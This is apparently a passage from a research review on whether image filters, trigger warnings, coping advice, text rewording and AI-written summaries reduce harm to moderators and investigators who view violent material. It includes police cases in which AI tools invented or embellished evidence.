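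Almost none of this research covers people like a freelance journalist translating massacre footage. It is hard to tell from the findings about moderators and police whether shielding would help her more or less than it helps them.

Most of these studies measured exposure in hours, days or numbers of files, so they counted a stabbing that a moderator watched through a blur the same as one she watched in full colour.

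## Whether blurring and greyscale reduce the harm

Unlike surveys, experiments can separate the effects of blurring and greyscale from those of the job, by showing some people unaltered pictures and others the filtered versions. The most careful experiment so far, reported in *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation* (Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues, 2026), found that neither filter left people calmer, in a better mood or with fewer intrusive memories. Two earlier experiments had more promising results.

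Companies introduced these features before any of these results came out. Microsoft released a review tool with blurring and black-and-white viewing in January 2019, and Facebook gave its moderators controls for blurring and muting that May. Das, Dang and Lease looked for an evaluation of Microsoft's tool but found none (*Fast, Accurate, and Healthier*, 2020).

It was reasonable to expect the filters to work, since blurring hides wounds and facial expressions, and greyscale removes the red from blood. *The effects of color and saturation on the enjoyment of real-life images* reports that viewers responded more strongly to both pleasant and unpleasant pictures in colour than in greyscale. But those viewers rated the pictures while looking at them, and moderators are often distressed later, when they remember an image involuntarily.

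### Two weeks in Google's review queues

*Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers* (Karunakaran and Ramakrishan, 2019) reports the first published test, which used Google's own moderators and live queues. The moderators worked normally for two weeks and then with a filter for two weeks. The filter turned images greyscale for 76 of them and blurred images for 37. Moderators with the greyscale filter could switch any or all images back to colour, and those with the blur could see through it by resting the mouse on the image.

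At the end of each fortnight they filled in the PANAS (Positive and Negative Affect Schedule), the usual questionnaire for momentary feelings ("affect"). It lists ten positive words, such as "interested" and "determined", and ten negative ones, such as "upset" and "afraid". People rate each word from 1 to 5, and the ratings add up to a positive score and a negative score, each between 10 and 50.

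Average positive affect rose in the greyscale group but fell in the blur group, and moderators complained that the blur was frustrating to work with. Neither filter changed negative affect by more than chance could explain.

The greyscale result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the images became less upsetting. Someone can feel more alert and enthusiastic while feeling just as scared. It is also hard to be sure that greyscale caused the rise, because the experiment compared each group with its own earlier scores. If the second fortnight's queue was milder, moderators would have felt better even without the filter.

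### Six ways to see nine pictures

Das and colleagues tested whether finer control over the blur would help. They hired workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, to sort pictures into sexual, graphic and safe. Each worker used one of six displays:

- clear pictures;
- a medium blur that stayed on;
- a strong blur that stayed on;
- a strong blur with a slider to weaken it;
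- a strong blur that a mouse click removed permanently from one small area;
- a strong blur that lifted from one small area only while the mouse hovered there.

The researchers measured accuracy, time and mood, and also asked how exhausting people would find the job.

| Display | Accuracy, compared with clear pictures | Said the work would drain them emotionally |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | | 40% |
| Fixed medium blur | 11.5 points lower | 30% |
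| Fixed strong blur | 26.9 points lower | 19% |
| Slider | 4.5 points lower | 36% |
| Click | 1.6 points lower | 51% |
| Hover | 0.4 points higher | 18% |

The small differences in accuracy between the three adjustable displays and the clear one could easily be due to chance. None of the displays detectably changed how long the task took.

The results for wellbeing were more mixed. People with the slider had higher positive affect than people who saw clear pictures, and people with the hover display expected less exhaustion. But no display reduced negative affect, and the differences in comfort and in the balance of good and bad feelings were small enough to be due to chance. Das and colleagues recommend the hover display.

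Lewitzka and colleagues suggest that the slider may have raised positive affect by giving people a sense of control, which Mihalache and Szostak also think protects workers. The exhaustion figures don't fit that explanation well. The click display also gave people control, but they expected it to be the most exhausting, perhaps because it took so many clicks. They expected the fixed strong blur, which gave them no control, to be only slightly more exhausting than hovering. Seeing less of the picture with little effort explains these answers at least as well as having control does.

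The answers about exhaustion are also predictions. One statement was "I would dread getting up in the morning and having to face another day", and participants responded to it after judging nine pictures. Three of the nine were violent or gory, and nearly half of the gory pictures in the study's collection were synthetic, such as cartoons. The method is a good test of whether people can sort blurred pictures, but its results are weak evidence of how a year of viewing such pictures would affect them.

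### The randomised test

Lewitzka and colleagues used harsher material and measured intrusions as well as mood. They published their hypotheses before collecting data, and they expected the filters to help, with greyscale helping more than blur.

In the first of two studies, 309 people on Mechanical Turk learned a set of rules modelled on Facebook's, then decided whether each of 32 images broke a rule and, if so, which one. Twenty-four of the images were disturbing, with subjects including dead bodies, torture and cruelty to animals. The rest were neutral or ambiguous, such as a soldier on a stretcher with no visible injury. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to see all the images clear, in greyscale or blurred, and participants could not change the setting.

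People completed the PANAS and a short anxiety questionnaire before and after the task. Then they read dull science articles for five minutes and pressed a key whenever one of the pictures came to mind without their trying. They also rated how vivid, unwanted and distressing these memories were.

The task raised negative affect and anxiety and lowered positive affect by much the same amount in all three groups, whether they saw clear, grey or blurred pictures. The number of intrusions and their unpleasantness didn't differ reliably between the groups either.

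A result like this can mean that the filters do nothing, or that the study was too small to detect what they do. To judge between these possibilities, Lewitzka and colleagues calculated Bayes factors. Here, a Bayes factor divides the probability of the observed results if the filters have some effect by their probability if the filters have none:

Bayes factor = P(results, given an effect) ÷ P(results, given no effect)

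A factor of 1 means the results are equally likely whether or not the filters make a difference. For anxiety the factor was 0.04, so the results were 25 times as likely if the filters make no difference as if they do. The factor was 0.05 for negative affect (20 times as likely), 0.06 for positive affect (about 17 times) and 0.10 for the number of intrusions (10 times). By the usual convention, a factor from 0.03 to 0.1 is strong evidence of no difference.

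The probability that filters work depends on both the Bayes factor and how plausible the idea was to begin with. After a factor of 0.04, someone who had thought the filters had an even chance of affecting anxiety should put the chance at about 4 per cent, and someone who had been 80 per cent sure should put it at about 14 per cent.

The factor also depends on the size of the effect expected. Lewitzka and colleagues had no theory to predict this, so they used a standard assumption that allows for both large and small effects. The evidence is therefore much stronger against a large benefit than against a slight one. They recruited enough people to detect a small-to-medium difference, but a slight benefit might still be worth having from a filter that is very easy to apply.

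The effect on intrusions is the least certain. In a second analysis better suited to counts, people who saw greyscale images had 13 per cent more intrusions than people who saw clear ones, but the margin of error ran from 25 per cent fewer to 69 per cent more. Greyscale could therefore still reduce intrusions by a useful amount. People who saw blurred images had 42 per cent more intrusions than people who saw clear ones, with a margin of error from 6 per cent fewer to roughly twice as many, so blurring is unlikely to have prevented many intrusions.

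### What people pick when they can choose

Facebook lets its moderators choose whether to use a filter, so the second study let participants choose too. This time each of 365 people picked one format and kept it for all 32 pictures. Seventy per cent picked clear images, 16 per cent greyscale and 14 per cent blur.

Half of those who chose clear pictures said they wanted to judge accurately. Others said they could tolerate gore, wanted to see the images as they really were, or were curious. Two per cent didn't want to leave the details to their imagination. CSAM moderators told Spence and colleagues of the same worry about accuracy, and it was common here even among people whose jobs didn't depend on it.

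Among people who chose a filter, about two-thirds of greyscale users and half of blur users said it made the task less upsetting. But filter users' anxiety rose and their positive affect fell about as much as other people's did. They had 8.8 intrusions in five minutes, compared with 9.2 for people who saw clear pictures, and they rated those intrusions as *more* distressing. *HateBuffer* (Park et al., 2025) found a similar gap between belief and measurement when hateful text was softened. Moderators' reports that a filter helps are therefore weak evidence that it protects them.

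But people who choose a blur probably differ from people who don't. Lewitzka and colleagues suggest that they are more sensitive to disturbing images, which would explain why their intrusions distressed them more. If so, the other results are harder to interpret. We would expect more sensitive people to end the task in a worse state than everyone else. On most measures the people who chose a blur didn't, but the filters could have helped them just enough to offset their greater sensitivity.

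The figures on negative affect give that possibility a little support. Negative affect rose slightly less among people who chose a filter, and the Bayes factor of 0.41 means the results were only about two and a half times as likely if there was no difference as if there was one. Lewitzka and colleagues rely on their first study because the filters did nothing for people who received them at random. That study is good evidence about the average person, but it can't rule out a benefit for the minority who would ask for a blur.

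Researchers could test whether blurring reduces harm by asking all participants which format they want and then granting the request to a random half. This would compare sensitive people with each other, although those who asked for blurred pictures and got clear ones might be annoyed at the refusal, which would distort the comparison.

### Why the results differ

None of the experiments found that the filters reduced negative feelings. Google's moderators felt no less negative with either filter, Das and colleagues found no difference between their six displays, and Lewitzka and colleagues found none when they assigned filters at random. The results for positive affect differed. Greyscale raised it at Google, and the slider raised it on Mechanical Turk.

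Lewitzka and colleagues attribute the Google result to expectation. Moderators who switch to grey images after two weeks of clear ones can guess the purpose of the change, and may feel better because they expect to. In the randomised study, each participant saw only one version and so could not compare the two.

Expectation alone can't explain the results. It should also have helped the moderators with the blur, but their positive affect fell. And it should have helped in the second Lewitzka study, where people chose a filter because they thought it would protect them. They still believed afterwards that it had, but their mood was no better. Lewitzka and colleagues say that a single choice at the start may not be enough to make people feel in control.

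Another possibility is that greyscale makes a long day at a screen more comfortable without making violence less upsetting. That would raise positive affect and leave negative affect unchanged, which is the pattern found at Google. Nobody has tested this explanation, and half an hour with 32 pictures would be too short to show the effect.

The kind of blur matters as well. Participants in Lewitzka and colleagues' experiment couldn't lift the blur, so the results don't show much about blurs that moderators can adjust picture by picture. The Google moderators could clear a picture by hovering over it and still found the blur irritating, while people with the hover display in Das and colleagues' experiment liked it well enough. At Google, hovering restored the original image, but in Das and colleagues' display it uncovered a small patch at a time, so people could check a hand for a weapon without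 seeing the face. The Google moderators also used their blur for two weeks, while Das and colleagues' participants saw only nine pictures, which may have been too few for the display to become irritating.

Lewitzka and colleagues suspect that people imagine the missing details. A viewer who sees a blurred figure on the ground may picture a corpse when the person is asleep, and someone who sees a dark puddle in greyscale may take it for blood. On a scale from 1 to 4, people who saw blurred images rated their effort to imagine the details at 3.8, and people who saw greyscale images rated their effort to imagine the colours at 2.8. Both groups said that what they imagined was fairly vivid. An imagined wound might then come back to mind as easily as one the viewer had actually seen, or even more easily, because the effort of picturing it ties it to other memories. Woodhams and Duran make a similar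 suggestion about people who read about violence.

The evidence for this explanation is thin. The researchers asked one group about details and the other about colours, so the two ratings aren't comparable, and they didn't check whether people who imagined more suffered more. In the second study, they asked everyone how clear the pictures were in their minds after the task. People who had seen filtered pictures remembered them less clearly than people who had seen the originals, so imagination had evidently not filled all the gaps. Yet the filtered pictures came back to mind just as often as the originals.

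If imagination is the problem, an assistant could describe what is under the blur, which a plain filter can't do. A moderator who reads that the man on the ground is asleep has no reason to imagine a corpse. None of these experiments compared blurred pictures with and without a one-line description, though it would be easy to do.

Only 5 to 8 per cent of Lewitzka and colleagues' participants said they had done any moderation, which may have meant no more than removing spam. Participants worked without a quota, looked at still pictures, and finished in about 35 minutes. Fourteen working moderators who reviewed the simulation thought it was a fair representation of their job, but the participants' exposure was tiny. Lewitzka and colleagues argue that a filter that fails with mild material is unlikely to succeed with worse. That is plausible for a single sitting but less convincing for cumulative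 harm, because a difference too small to measure in half an hour could add up over a thousand shifts.

### Drawings, cartoons and smoothing

Blur removes detail indiscriminately, so several teams have tried filters that keep the outline of a scene and remove its texture. The earliest of these studies, *Automatic Visual Censoring* by Besançon, Semmo and colleagues, tested a range of effects on images and videos of surgery. Surgeons judged whether the pictures still conveyed what they needed to, and lay people judged how repulsive they were. The surgeons found many of the artistic effects unusable. Smoothing that flattens surfaces but leaves edges sharp did well with both groups, and changing the colours was less effective. However, the surgeons needed the information and the lay people needed the relief, whereas a moderator needs both from the same picture.

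Sarridis, Papadopoulou and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Viewer Impact from Disturbing Imagery Using AI Filters*, tested filters on people who use violent images at work. Of their 107 participants, mostly journalists and human rights investigators, 57 per cent came across disturbing material at least several times a week. An AI model redrew photographs as a black-and-white drawing, a lightly coloured drawing or a Renaissance-style painting. The researchers compared these with blurring the whole picture and blurring only the disturbing part.

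Participants looked at one picture in each style, rated seven negative feelings, described what they saw, and then rated the original. Afterwards they saw four more pictures in all five styles, rated how disturbing each version was, and said how much they would use each filter at work.

| Filter | Fall in negative feelings | Could say what the picture showed | How disturbing (1 to 5) | Would use it at work (1 to 5) |
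|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-and-white drawing | 30% | 97% | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Coloured drawing | 18% | 82% | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| Painting | 38% | 81% | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| Blur over everything | 26% | 7% | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Blur over the disturbing part | 26% | 96% | 3.4 | 3.5 |

The black-and-white drawing did best overall. One participant could tell from it that a dead man lay in front of two people, and that they were probably not soldiers because one wore flip-flops. An investigator might need that kind of detail. The full blur hid almost everything but reduced negative feelings no more than the drawing did.

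The falls in the first column don't show that the drawing protects people. Participants knew the purpose of the study and rated each filtered picture just before its original, the arrangement most likely to produce the result the researchers hoped for. That part of the study also used a different picture for each style, so the column can't be used to rank the filters. The ratings of how disturbing each version was can be used for that, because they covered the same pictures in all five styles. But Sarridis and colleagues didn't measure anxiety or intrusions afterwards, and in the Lewitzka study people said a filter had helped even though those measures showed no benefit.

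The last column, which may be the most useful, shows that these professionals most wanted the partial blur, even though they had rated it the most disturbing filter. Like the people who chose clear pictures for accuracy, they put information ahead of comfort. One wrote that for an investigation, "I will always eventually have to look at the original." Another complained that filters sometimes "make you imagine whatever you want".

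Several suggested using the drawing before or after the original rather than as a replacement. It could prepare them for the original, or let them go through a large batch and open only the pictures that mattered. Someone who had already examined a picture could also return to a drawn version to check a uniform or a street sign. An assistant could easily offer all of these options. Using the drawing for repeat viewing carries the least risk to accuracy, because the investigator has already seen what it leaves out.

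An experiment on video moderation suggests that a stronger filter can reduce distress by hiding the event. Lee, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Intervention Techniques to Alleviate Negative Emotions during Video Content Moderation Tasks*, gave 280 people on Mechanical Turk ten short videos of car crashes and asked about the weather, the place and the number of cars. Forty people saw the clips unaltered, and other groups of 40 saw them blurred, in greyscale or as cartoons. (The rest saw unaltered clips along with encouraging messages or pleasant videos.)

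Six of the ten negative feelings on the PANAS rose among people who saw the unaltered clips. Six also rose with greyscale and five with blur, so those filters did very little. None rose with the cartoon filter, but people who saw that version answered only 13 of 30 questions correctly, compared with 22 for the unaltered clips. They may have stayed calm because they couldn't make out the crash.

Lee and colleagues also tested whether each group's feelings had changed, but not whether one group's had changed more than another's. If a rise just reaches significance in one group and just misses it in another, the groups can seem to differ when they hardly do. The clips were also mild. For ethical reasons they showed no injured people or animals, and some participants in the follow-up studies said such crashes were too familiar to upset them much.

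One follow-up ran for three days with nine people, three of whom watched clips with a cartoon filter. These three answered about 46 of 60 questions correctly, slightly more than the three who watched unaltered clips. Lee and colleagues think that the Mechanical Turk workers had rushed, and that careful viewers can cope with the filter. Groups of three are too small to tell whether they are right. Three weeks later none of the nine reported any lasting effect, even those who had watched without a filter, so there was no lasting harm that the filter could have prevented.

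### What the filters cost in accuracy

The loss of accuracy is clearest with fixed blur. In Das and colleagues' experiment, accuracy fell by 11.5 percentage points with medium blur and 26.9 with stronger blur. In the crash videos, it fell by about 15 points. If an employer expects 95 per cent accuracy, even medium blur would put a moderator well below the target.

Lewitzka and colleagues found almost no loss of accuracy with filters. Of the 14 pictures that plainly broke the rules, people caught 13.6 on average when the pictures were clear and 13.4 or 13.5 with a filter. These figures probably understate the loss. While preparing the study, the researchers replaced any picture that people couldn't identify through the blur, or weakened the blur until they could. They also excluded 55 people for making too many mistakes, including anyone who misjudged even one of the eight harmless pictures.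 If the blur caused some of those mistakes, the comparison leaves out the people it misled. Lewitzka and colleagues call the accuracy check exploratory.

Choosing pictures that remain readable also complicates the main result. A blur light enough to leave a torture scene recognisable may be too light to reduce distress much, and the researchers didn't check whether it had made the blood and wounds less noticeable. A heavier blur might protect people better but would stop them from doing the job. This trade-off applies to any fixed blur over a whole picture.

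Greyscale impairs performance less than blurring does. Scores fell by about four points with the crash videos and one in the Lewitzka study, and Das and colleagues report that Google's moderators still flagged the most extreme images effectively. However, none of these tasks depended on colour. A forensic examiner who has to date a bruise would lose far more than four points, and so might a moderator who has to decide whether a stain is blood or oil.

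Adjustable blur is the only kind of blur that doesn't measurably reduce accuracy or slow the work. That result comes from one experiment, in which the researchers had removed ambiguous pictures beforehand. Borderline cases make up much of a real moderator's queue, and she would probably lift the blur from most of them. She would then decide as accurately as she would without blur, but she would also see nearly as much distressing material.

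### The trial nobody has run

None of these experiments measured whether moderators who use an adjustable filter at work develop fewer symptoms over months or years. The Google trial had real moderators but lasted four weeks, and it measured their wellbeing only with the PANAS. Lewitzka and colleagues measured intrusions, but only for five minutes, in people who mostly went back to other work. Ethics and the law rule out experiments of this kind with CSAM, so researchers studying police examiners may have to compare units that adopt a filter at different times.

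For other moderators, a proper trial is feasible. An employer could randomly assign people to a tool that opens images blurred or one that opens them clear, with the same controls in both, and measure their PTSD symptoms before they start and again after six months. This would also test the protective default itself, which the Lewitzka study didn't do because it set no default and made everyone choose. The tool would need to log how much of each image people uncovered, because otherwise a finding of no benefit could mean either that blurring doesn't help or that nobody left it on.

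Such a trial would need about 400 moderators in each group to have a good chance of detecting a benefit as small as a fifth of the usual spread in symptoms between people. The *Scola* settlement alone covered more than 14,000 moderators. The obstacle is the legal risk that Spence and DeMarco describe for companies that study their own staff.

Researchers could test muting much sooner. None of these experiments did, although moderators have told interviewers that sound is often the worst part of a video, and a participant in Lee and colleagues' study said the sound still scared them when the picture was altered.

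## Whether warnings, summaries and softened text help

A text assistant can warn the user before it answers, suggest ways to cope, reword the material, or summarise it so that she doesn't have to open the original. Most of the research is on warnings, and it finds that people who are warned feel more anxious before they look and no better afterwards. There is much less evidence on rewording and summaries.

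### Warnings

Instagram covers some pictures with a blur and a warning that the content may be sensitive. In *A nervous wait*, Takarangi, Bridgland and Simister (2023) tested these screens in three studies. In the first, people spent five minutes looking at pleasant and neutral pictures mixed with screens they could lift. *Instagram’s content warning screens may increase anxiety, study finds* (Lubag, 2024) reports that those who lifted more screens became more anxious, but the pictures underneath could explain that. In the second study, nobody could lift a screen, and people who saw only the screens still became more anxious. In the third, everyone saw negative pictures, half of them with a screen before each one. The screens didn't make the pictures any less upsetting.

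These results fit the wider research. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings*, Bridgland, Jones and Bellet (2023) combined all the experiments on warnings they could find, 12 studies with more than 7,000 participants. Nearly all the results came from samples that included trauma survivors. Life in Mind's summary of the 2022 preprint, published under the same title, gives the size of each effect as *d*, the difference between people who got a warning and people who didn't, divided by the usual spread between individuals.

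| Outcome | Effect of a warning (*d*) | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Distress before seeing the material | 0.43 | 0.09 to 0.77 |
| Distress after seeing it | 0.02 | −0.05 to 0.10 |
| Avoiding the material | 0.06 | −0.09 to 0.21 |
| Understanding it | 0.06 | −0.02 to 0.14 |

A *d* of 0.43 means that the average person who has just read a warning is more distressed than about two-thirds of people who haven't read one. The margin of error is wide, so the true effect could be slight or large. The estimate for distress afterwards is much more certain, and any benefit is too small to matter.

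*The Illusion of 'Following the Science' in the War Over Trigger Warnings*, an essay by three researchers for the American academic association Heterodox Academy, suggests that warnings fail because they tell people something upsetting is coming but not what to do about it. In one study, people described what came to mind when they saw a warning about their own worst experience, and most didn't mention any useful way of coping.

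The researchers also doubt that better wording would help, because vague and specific warnings had produced similar results. A newer experiment gives some reason to disagree. *How the wording of a trigger warning changes our psychological response* (Setionago, 2026) describes how the psychologist Hannah Willems and her colleagues showed 143 adults a 12-minute film of physical and sexual violence and a fatal car crash. Before the film, one group read a warning that described the violence and the reactions it might cause, another read only that the film might be distressing, and a third saw just an age restriction. All three groups then kept a diary of unwanted memories for three days.

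The groups were equally anxious after the film, but people who had read the vague warning had more intrusions over the next three days than those who had read the detailed one. The group without a warning had no such increase. The vague warning may therefore have done harm, and there is no sign that the detailed one did better than no warning. Each group had fewer than 50 people, so the study needs repeating. *How to Design a Trigger Warning* (Willems, Glombiewski and colleagues, 2026) has since reported two studies that favour warnings which name both the content and the likely reactions.

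*Adding brief content-related information to sensitive-content screens* (2024) found that a screen with a brief description made people no more anxious than a screen without one, but a detailed description made them more anxious. For the knife video, "This describes a fatal stabbing" is therefore a better notice than "This may be distressing" or a list of the wounds.

### What a professional can do with a notice

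These experiments tested members of the public, who weren't using the material for work. A content moderator already expects violence, so she learns less from a notice and it probably alarms her less. Researchers haven't established whether the extra anxiety fades over a day of repeated notices or returns each time.

A professional can also use a notice in ways the participants couldn't. Someone who knows that a clip shows a stabbing can turn the sound off before it starts, or leave it until a colleague is nearby. The experiments measured how people felt, not whether they planned better, and most gave people nothing to plan. If warnings fail because people don't know what to do with them, they might work better for someone with several ways to respond. This would be easy to test by giving all moderators the same notice and letting only half postpone the item.

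Describing the content helps most when the user is free not to look. *Beyond the blur*, a thesis on Instagram's screens, found that people uncovered content least often when the screen described it. A lawyer searching 300 documents for a date can skip the autopsy report if she knows what it is. A moderator with a quota has to view everything, so a description may only make her dread what she is about to see.

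The purpose of honest notice is to tell the user what she is about to open, which a warning can do even if it doesn't soothe her. But an assistant shouldn't present a warning as protection, and an employer shouldn't count one as a safety measure. There also isn't good evidence that warnings make people feel respected. Participants in the film experiment reported feeling respected whether or not they received one.

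### Advice to imagine bulletproof glass

An assistant may also offer advice on coping, some of it untested. Several guides for journalists and investigators suggest imagining bulletproof glass between yourself and the screen. An assistant that learned from such guides could easily repeat the tip to a journalist about to watch footage of a massacre.

In *No evidence of protection*, McDonough, Lewitzka and colleagues (2026) tested it on 202 people from Mechanical Turk, with much the same task and measures that Lewitzka and colleagues used for filters. Half of the participants first described where the glass would stand on their desk, then received three reminders to imagine it as they worked.

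People who had imagined the glass averaged 9.4 intrusions in five minutes, compared with 9.9 for the others. Anxiety and mood worsened by about the same amount in both groups. A useful effect on intrusions is still possible, since the margin of error runs from 36 per cent fewer to 44 per cent more.

Imagining the glass may have changed what the intrusions were like. People who did so rated theirs as less vivid (4.8 out of 7, compared with 5.6), less unwanted and less intrusive, but not reliably less distressing. McDonough and colleagues still advise against recommending the technique to moderators, partly because it could give them a false sense of protection.

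People's own reports of whether the technique helped would have been misleading. Forty of the 100 people who imagined the glass said it had helped, but their anxiety rose more than that of the other 60, by 6.2 points compared with 3.7 on a scale from 6 to 24. As with people who choose a blur, the most sensitive may be the most eager to believe that something is protecting them. An assistant can still mention the technique to someone who asks for ideas, as long as it adds that the one experiment found no effect on anxiety or the number of intrusions.

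### Rewording hateful posts

Unlike warnings and advice, rewording changes what the moderator reads. In the main experiment, *HateBuffer*, researchers in South Korea built a tool that edits hateful comments. It puts a grey cover over the words for the person or group under attack and replaces insulting expressions with milder ones. In "Korea's downfall is once again caused by women", for example, the tool covers "women" and turns "downfall" into "embarrassing moment". The moderator can click on either change to see the original.

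The researchers asked 80 people to delete or keep each of 100 comments on an imaginary news site, half of them hateful. Only 11 participants had moderated before, mostly in online communities. One group of 20 saw the original text, a second saw it with the targets covered, a third saw it with the insults reworded, and the fourth had the full tool. Mood scores measure the balance of good and bad feelings, from −24 to 24, and higher fatigue scores mean more fatigue.

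| Version | Mood, before and after | Fatigue, before and after | Correct decisions | Hateful comments deleted | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 12.0, 2.0 | 2.6, 9.1 | 79% | 62% | 18.1 |
| Targets covered | 10.7, 2.7 | 2.3, 6.2 | 75% | 54% | 18.1 |
| Insults reworded | 10.4, 0.2 | 2.8, 8.4 | 80% | 67% | 26.1 |
| Full tool | 10.4, −0.3 | 3.8, 10.5 | 79% | 71% | 25.2 |

Everyone felt worse and more tired by the end, and none of the versions made a detectable difference. The differences in accuracy, and in how many hateful comments people deleted, could also be due to chance. With 20 people in each group, the study could reliably detect only large effects, so it might have missed a modest benefit or drawback of rewording.

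The clearest effect was that people who read reworded comments took about 40 per cent longer. They spent the extra time working out what the writer had really said. The researchers think that this effort, and the longer exposure it caused, may have cancelled out any benefit from the milder words. Lewitzka and colleagues suspect a similar problem with blurred pictures, where viewers may imagine what they can't see.

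People rated the altered comments less hateful, at about 3.6 out of 5 for severity, compared with 3.9 for the originals. The researchers treat this as a sign of protection, but softening the text could also distort people's judgement. If a platform penalises worse abuse more harshly, a moderator who reads a softened post may choose too light a penalty.

Rewording can also hide the reason for deleting a comment. In interviews, some people who could see only the altered text wanted to change their decisions. They had kept comments that used a slur for the target, because the tool had covered the slur or replaced it with a neutral name. Others deleted comments they should have kept. One participant said she often deleted comments after "imagining the worst-case scenario".

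Being able to see the original prevents some of these errors, but people used this option very differently. Half of the interviewees from the full-tool group revealed the originals often because they wanted to decide correctly, while one person revealed the insults only twice because not looking was less stressful. An employer might therefore find that moderators who protect themselves make less reliable decisions than those who often view the originals and so go largely unprotected.

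The experiment probably makes rewording look safer than it would be in practice. People had already marked the targets and insults in the comments, so the tool didn't have to find them. A language model, GPT-4o, then wrote ten versions of each comment, and software discarded those that strayed too far from the original meaning. Two researchers picked the best three from the rest, which nobody would do for a live queue.

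When a user appeals the removal of her comment, she will defend the words she wrote, but the moderator may have judged a summary or softened version. Whoever hears the appeal should read the original.

Some participants mentioned a benefit that the questionnaires didn't measure. One person who read the original comments, some of which attacked baseball players, began to wonder whether the players really had done something wrong. People who read altered comments said the changes helped them keep their distance from such opinions. If moderators gradually absorb the prejudices they read, softening the text might protect them in a way that a mood questionnaire after an hour couldn't detect. Testing this would take a study of several months.

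### Summaries in place of the original

A summary can spare the user more than rewording can, because she may never need to see the original. PoliceAI, the national centre for AI in policing in England and Wales, is working on technology that identifies and categorises images of child sexual abuse. The National Police Chiefs' Council's announcement *New AI centre to free up frontline time, speed up justice* (2026) says this will reduce officers' exposure to the images but gives no figures on accuracy or officers' health. The UK government's *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI) factsheet* mentions a trial of AI summaries of case files.

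Direct evidence on whether summaries protect anyone is scarce. None of the experiments on blurring, warnings and rewording gave people a description in place of the original and then measured their distress. The argument for summaries is that people can't have intrusive memories of footage they haven't watched, though they may still picture what they read.

A summary can leave out the detail that decides a case, or invent one. In June 2026, PoliceAI told forces to pause using commercial AI tools for court documents because of similar concerns. IBTimes UK's *UK Police Were Found Using AI in Court Statements* (2026) describes an order to forces across England and Wales, while VinciWorks' *Police told to hit pause on AI-generated court statements* describes a narrower intervention in several forces. Officers had been using the tools to turn interviews into court statements and to prepare documents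 for disclosure to the defence. The head of PoliceAI, Alex Murray, said the technology had to be reliable "beyond reasonable doubt".

West Midlands Police had already relied on false information from Microsoft's Copilot, an AI assistant, while preparing material on a proposed ban on Maccabi Tel Aviv supporters at a match in November 2025. Police Professional's *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI* (2026) reports that Copilot had generated an account of disorder at an earlier match that had never taken place.

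Omissions are harder to catch than fabrications. An officer can check whether a match mentioned in a summary took place, but to find out that the summary left out a witness's remark, she has to read the whole interview, which the summary was meant to spare her. The defence relies on a disclosure schedule to learn what the police have gathered. If an AI tool overlooks a document when preparing the schedule, the defence may never learn that the document exists.

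Changing only the tone can corrupt evidence too. *AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal* (Dolan and Hill, 2026) describes the case of Jerome Gibson, who received a 44-month sentence for offences that included threatening a woman with a knife. A police officer had given Copilot the victim's interview and asked for a statement that would make a judge weep. The sentencing judge recognised the rhetoric and relied only on a few facts the victim had actually given, such as the balaclava her attacker wore. The Court of Appeal therefore found the statement hadn't increased the sentence. But it called the officer's conduct "deplorable" and said nobody should ever rely on a statement prepared this way.

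An assistant that shields its user makes an account less upsetting, where that officer made it more so, but the objection is much the same if the result goes before a court. The words are no longer the witness's own. The officer's intention to influence the sentence made his conduct worse, but well-meant softening could also mislead a judge about what the victim went through. An investigator can use a softened version to navigate a file, as long as she quotes the original.

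The police are still pursuing the technology through PoliceAI, which is developing its own tool to prepare and check case files, with pilots in 2026 and a national launch planned for 2027. Meanwhile, the College of Policing's *National training for responsible use of generative AI* (2026) tells officers not to use Copilot to create, review or edit evidential material without specific approval.

The usual safeguard is for a person to check the output against the original. Police Professional points out that this takes back some of the time the tool saves. With distressing material it also removes some of the protection, since the checker has to look at the original. An assistant can limit the exposure by attaching a time or page number to each statement, so that an investigator can confirm a wound by watching three seconds of video. This works well for catching invented details but does little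 to catch omissions.

The amount of checking needed depends on how much harm a mistake could do. Suppose descriptions leave out the deciding detail in one video out of 50. A moderator who judged 400 videos a day from descriptions alone would get up to eight wrong for that reason. Her employer might accept that, since a 95 per cent accuracy target allows 20 mistakes a day. A court shouldn't accept even one mistake that could lead it to convict an innocent person.

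### Three descriptions of the knife attack

An assistant can also spare the user some distress by choosing its words carefully. Here are three ways it might describe the knife video to the moderator:

- **Graphic:** "He drives the knife into the man's stomach four times. The man screams and clutches at himself, and a loop of gut slips out between his fingers before he dies."
- **Clinical:** "One man stabs another four times in the abdomen. Bowel is visible from 0:41. There is no throat injury or dismemberment. The victim appears to die at 1:10. The setting is a street, with no medical treatment."
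- **Euphemistic:** "A man is badly hurt in an altercation."

Under Meta's policy, exposed organs outside a medical setting mean removal, while many other violent deaths stay up behind a warning screen.

| What the moderator has to decide | Graphic | Clinical | Euphemistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the video show a violent death? | Yes | Yes | Can't tell |
| Does it show exposed organs? | Yes | Yes | Can't tell |
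| Can she rule out throat-slitting and dismemberment? | Only by assuming that the description would have mentioned them | Yes | No |
| Does the medical exception apply? | Probably not | No | Probably not |

The clinical version supports every decision that the graphic one does, and it settles the question about other injuries more reliably. With the euphemism, the moderator could not choose between removal and a warning screen without watching the video. "Altercation" also wrongly suggests that both men were fighting, and a defence lawyer who relied on it might base her case on a fight that never happened.

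We don't know how much distress the clinical wording would prevent. The *HateBuffer* results are a reason for caution, since participants found the softened comments less severe but felt no better. However, the clinical description has almost no downside for the moderator, who can ask for a fuller account if she needs one, so even a small benefit would justify it.

Clinical wording works better for violence than for hate speech. Plain words can convey the events that make footage of a stabbing break the rules, whereas a hateful caption often breaks them because of the words it uses. The assistant could report that the caption "uses an ethnic slur against the victim", which gives the moderator the relevant fact without repeating the slur. But the assistant might not recognise the slur, so the moderator should always be able to see the full caption.

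"There is no throat injury" is the most useful line in the clinical description because it lets the moderator rule out that injury without watching the video. It is also the riskiest, because the injury could appear in frames the assistant has not examined. An assistant that has examined only eight frames should write "no throat injury in the eight frames examined".

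## Whether time limits, breaks and automated sorting help

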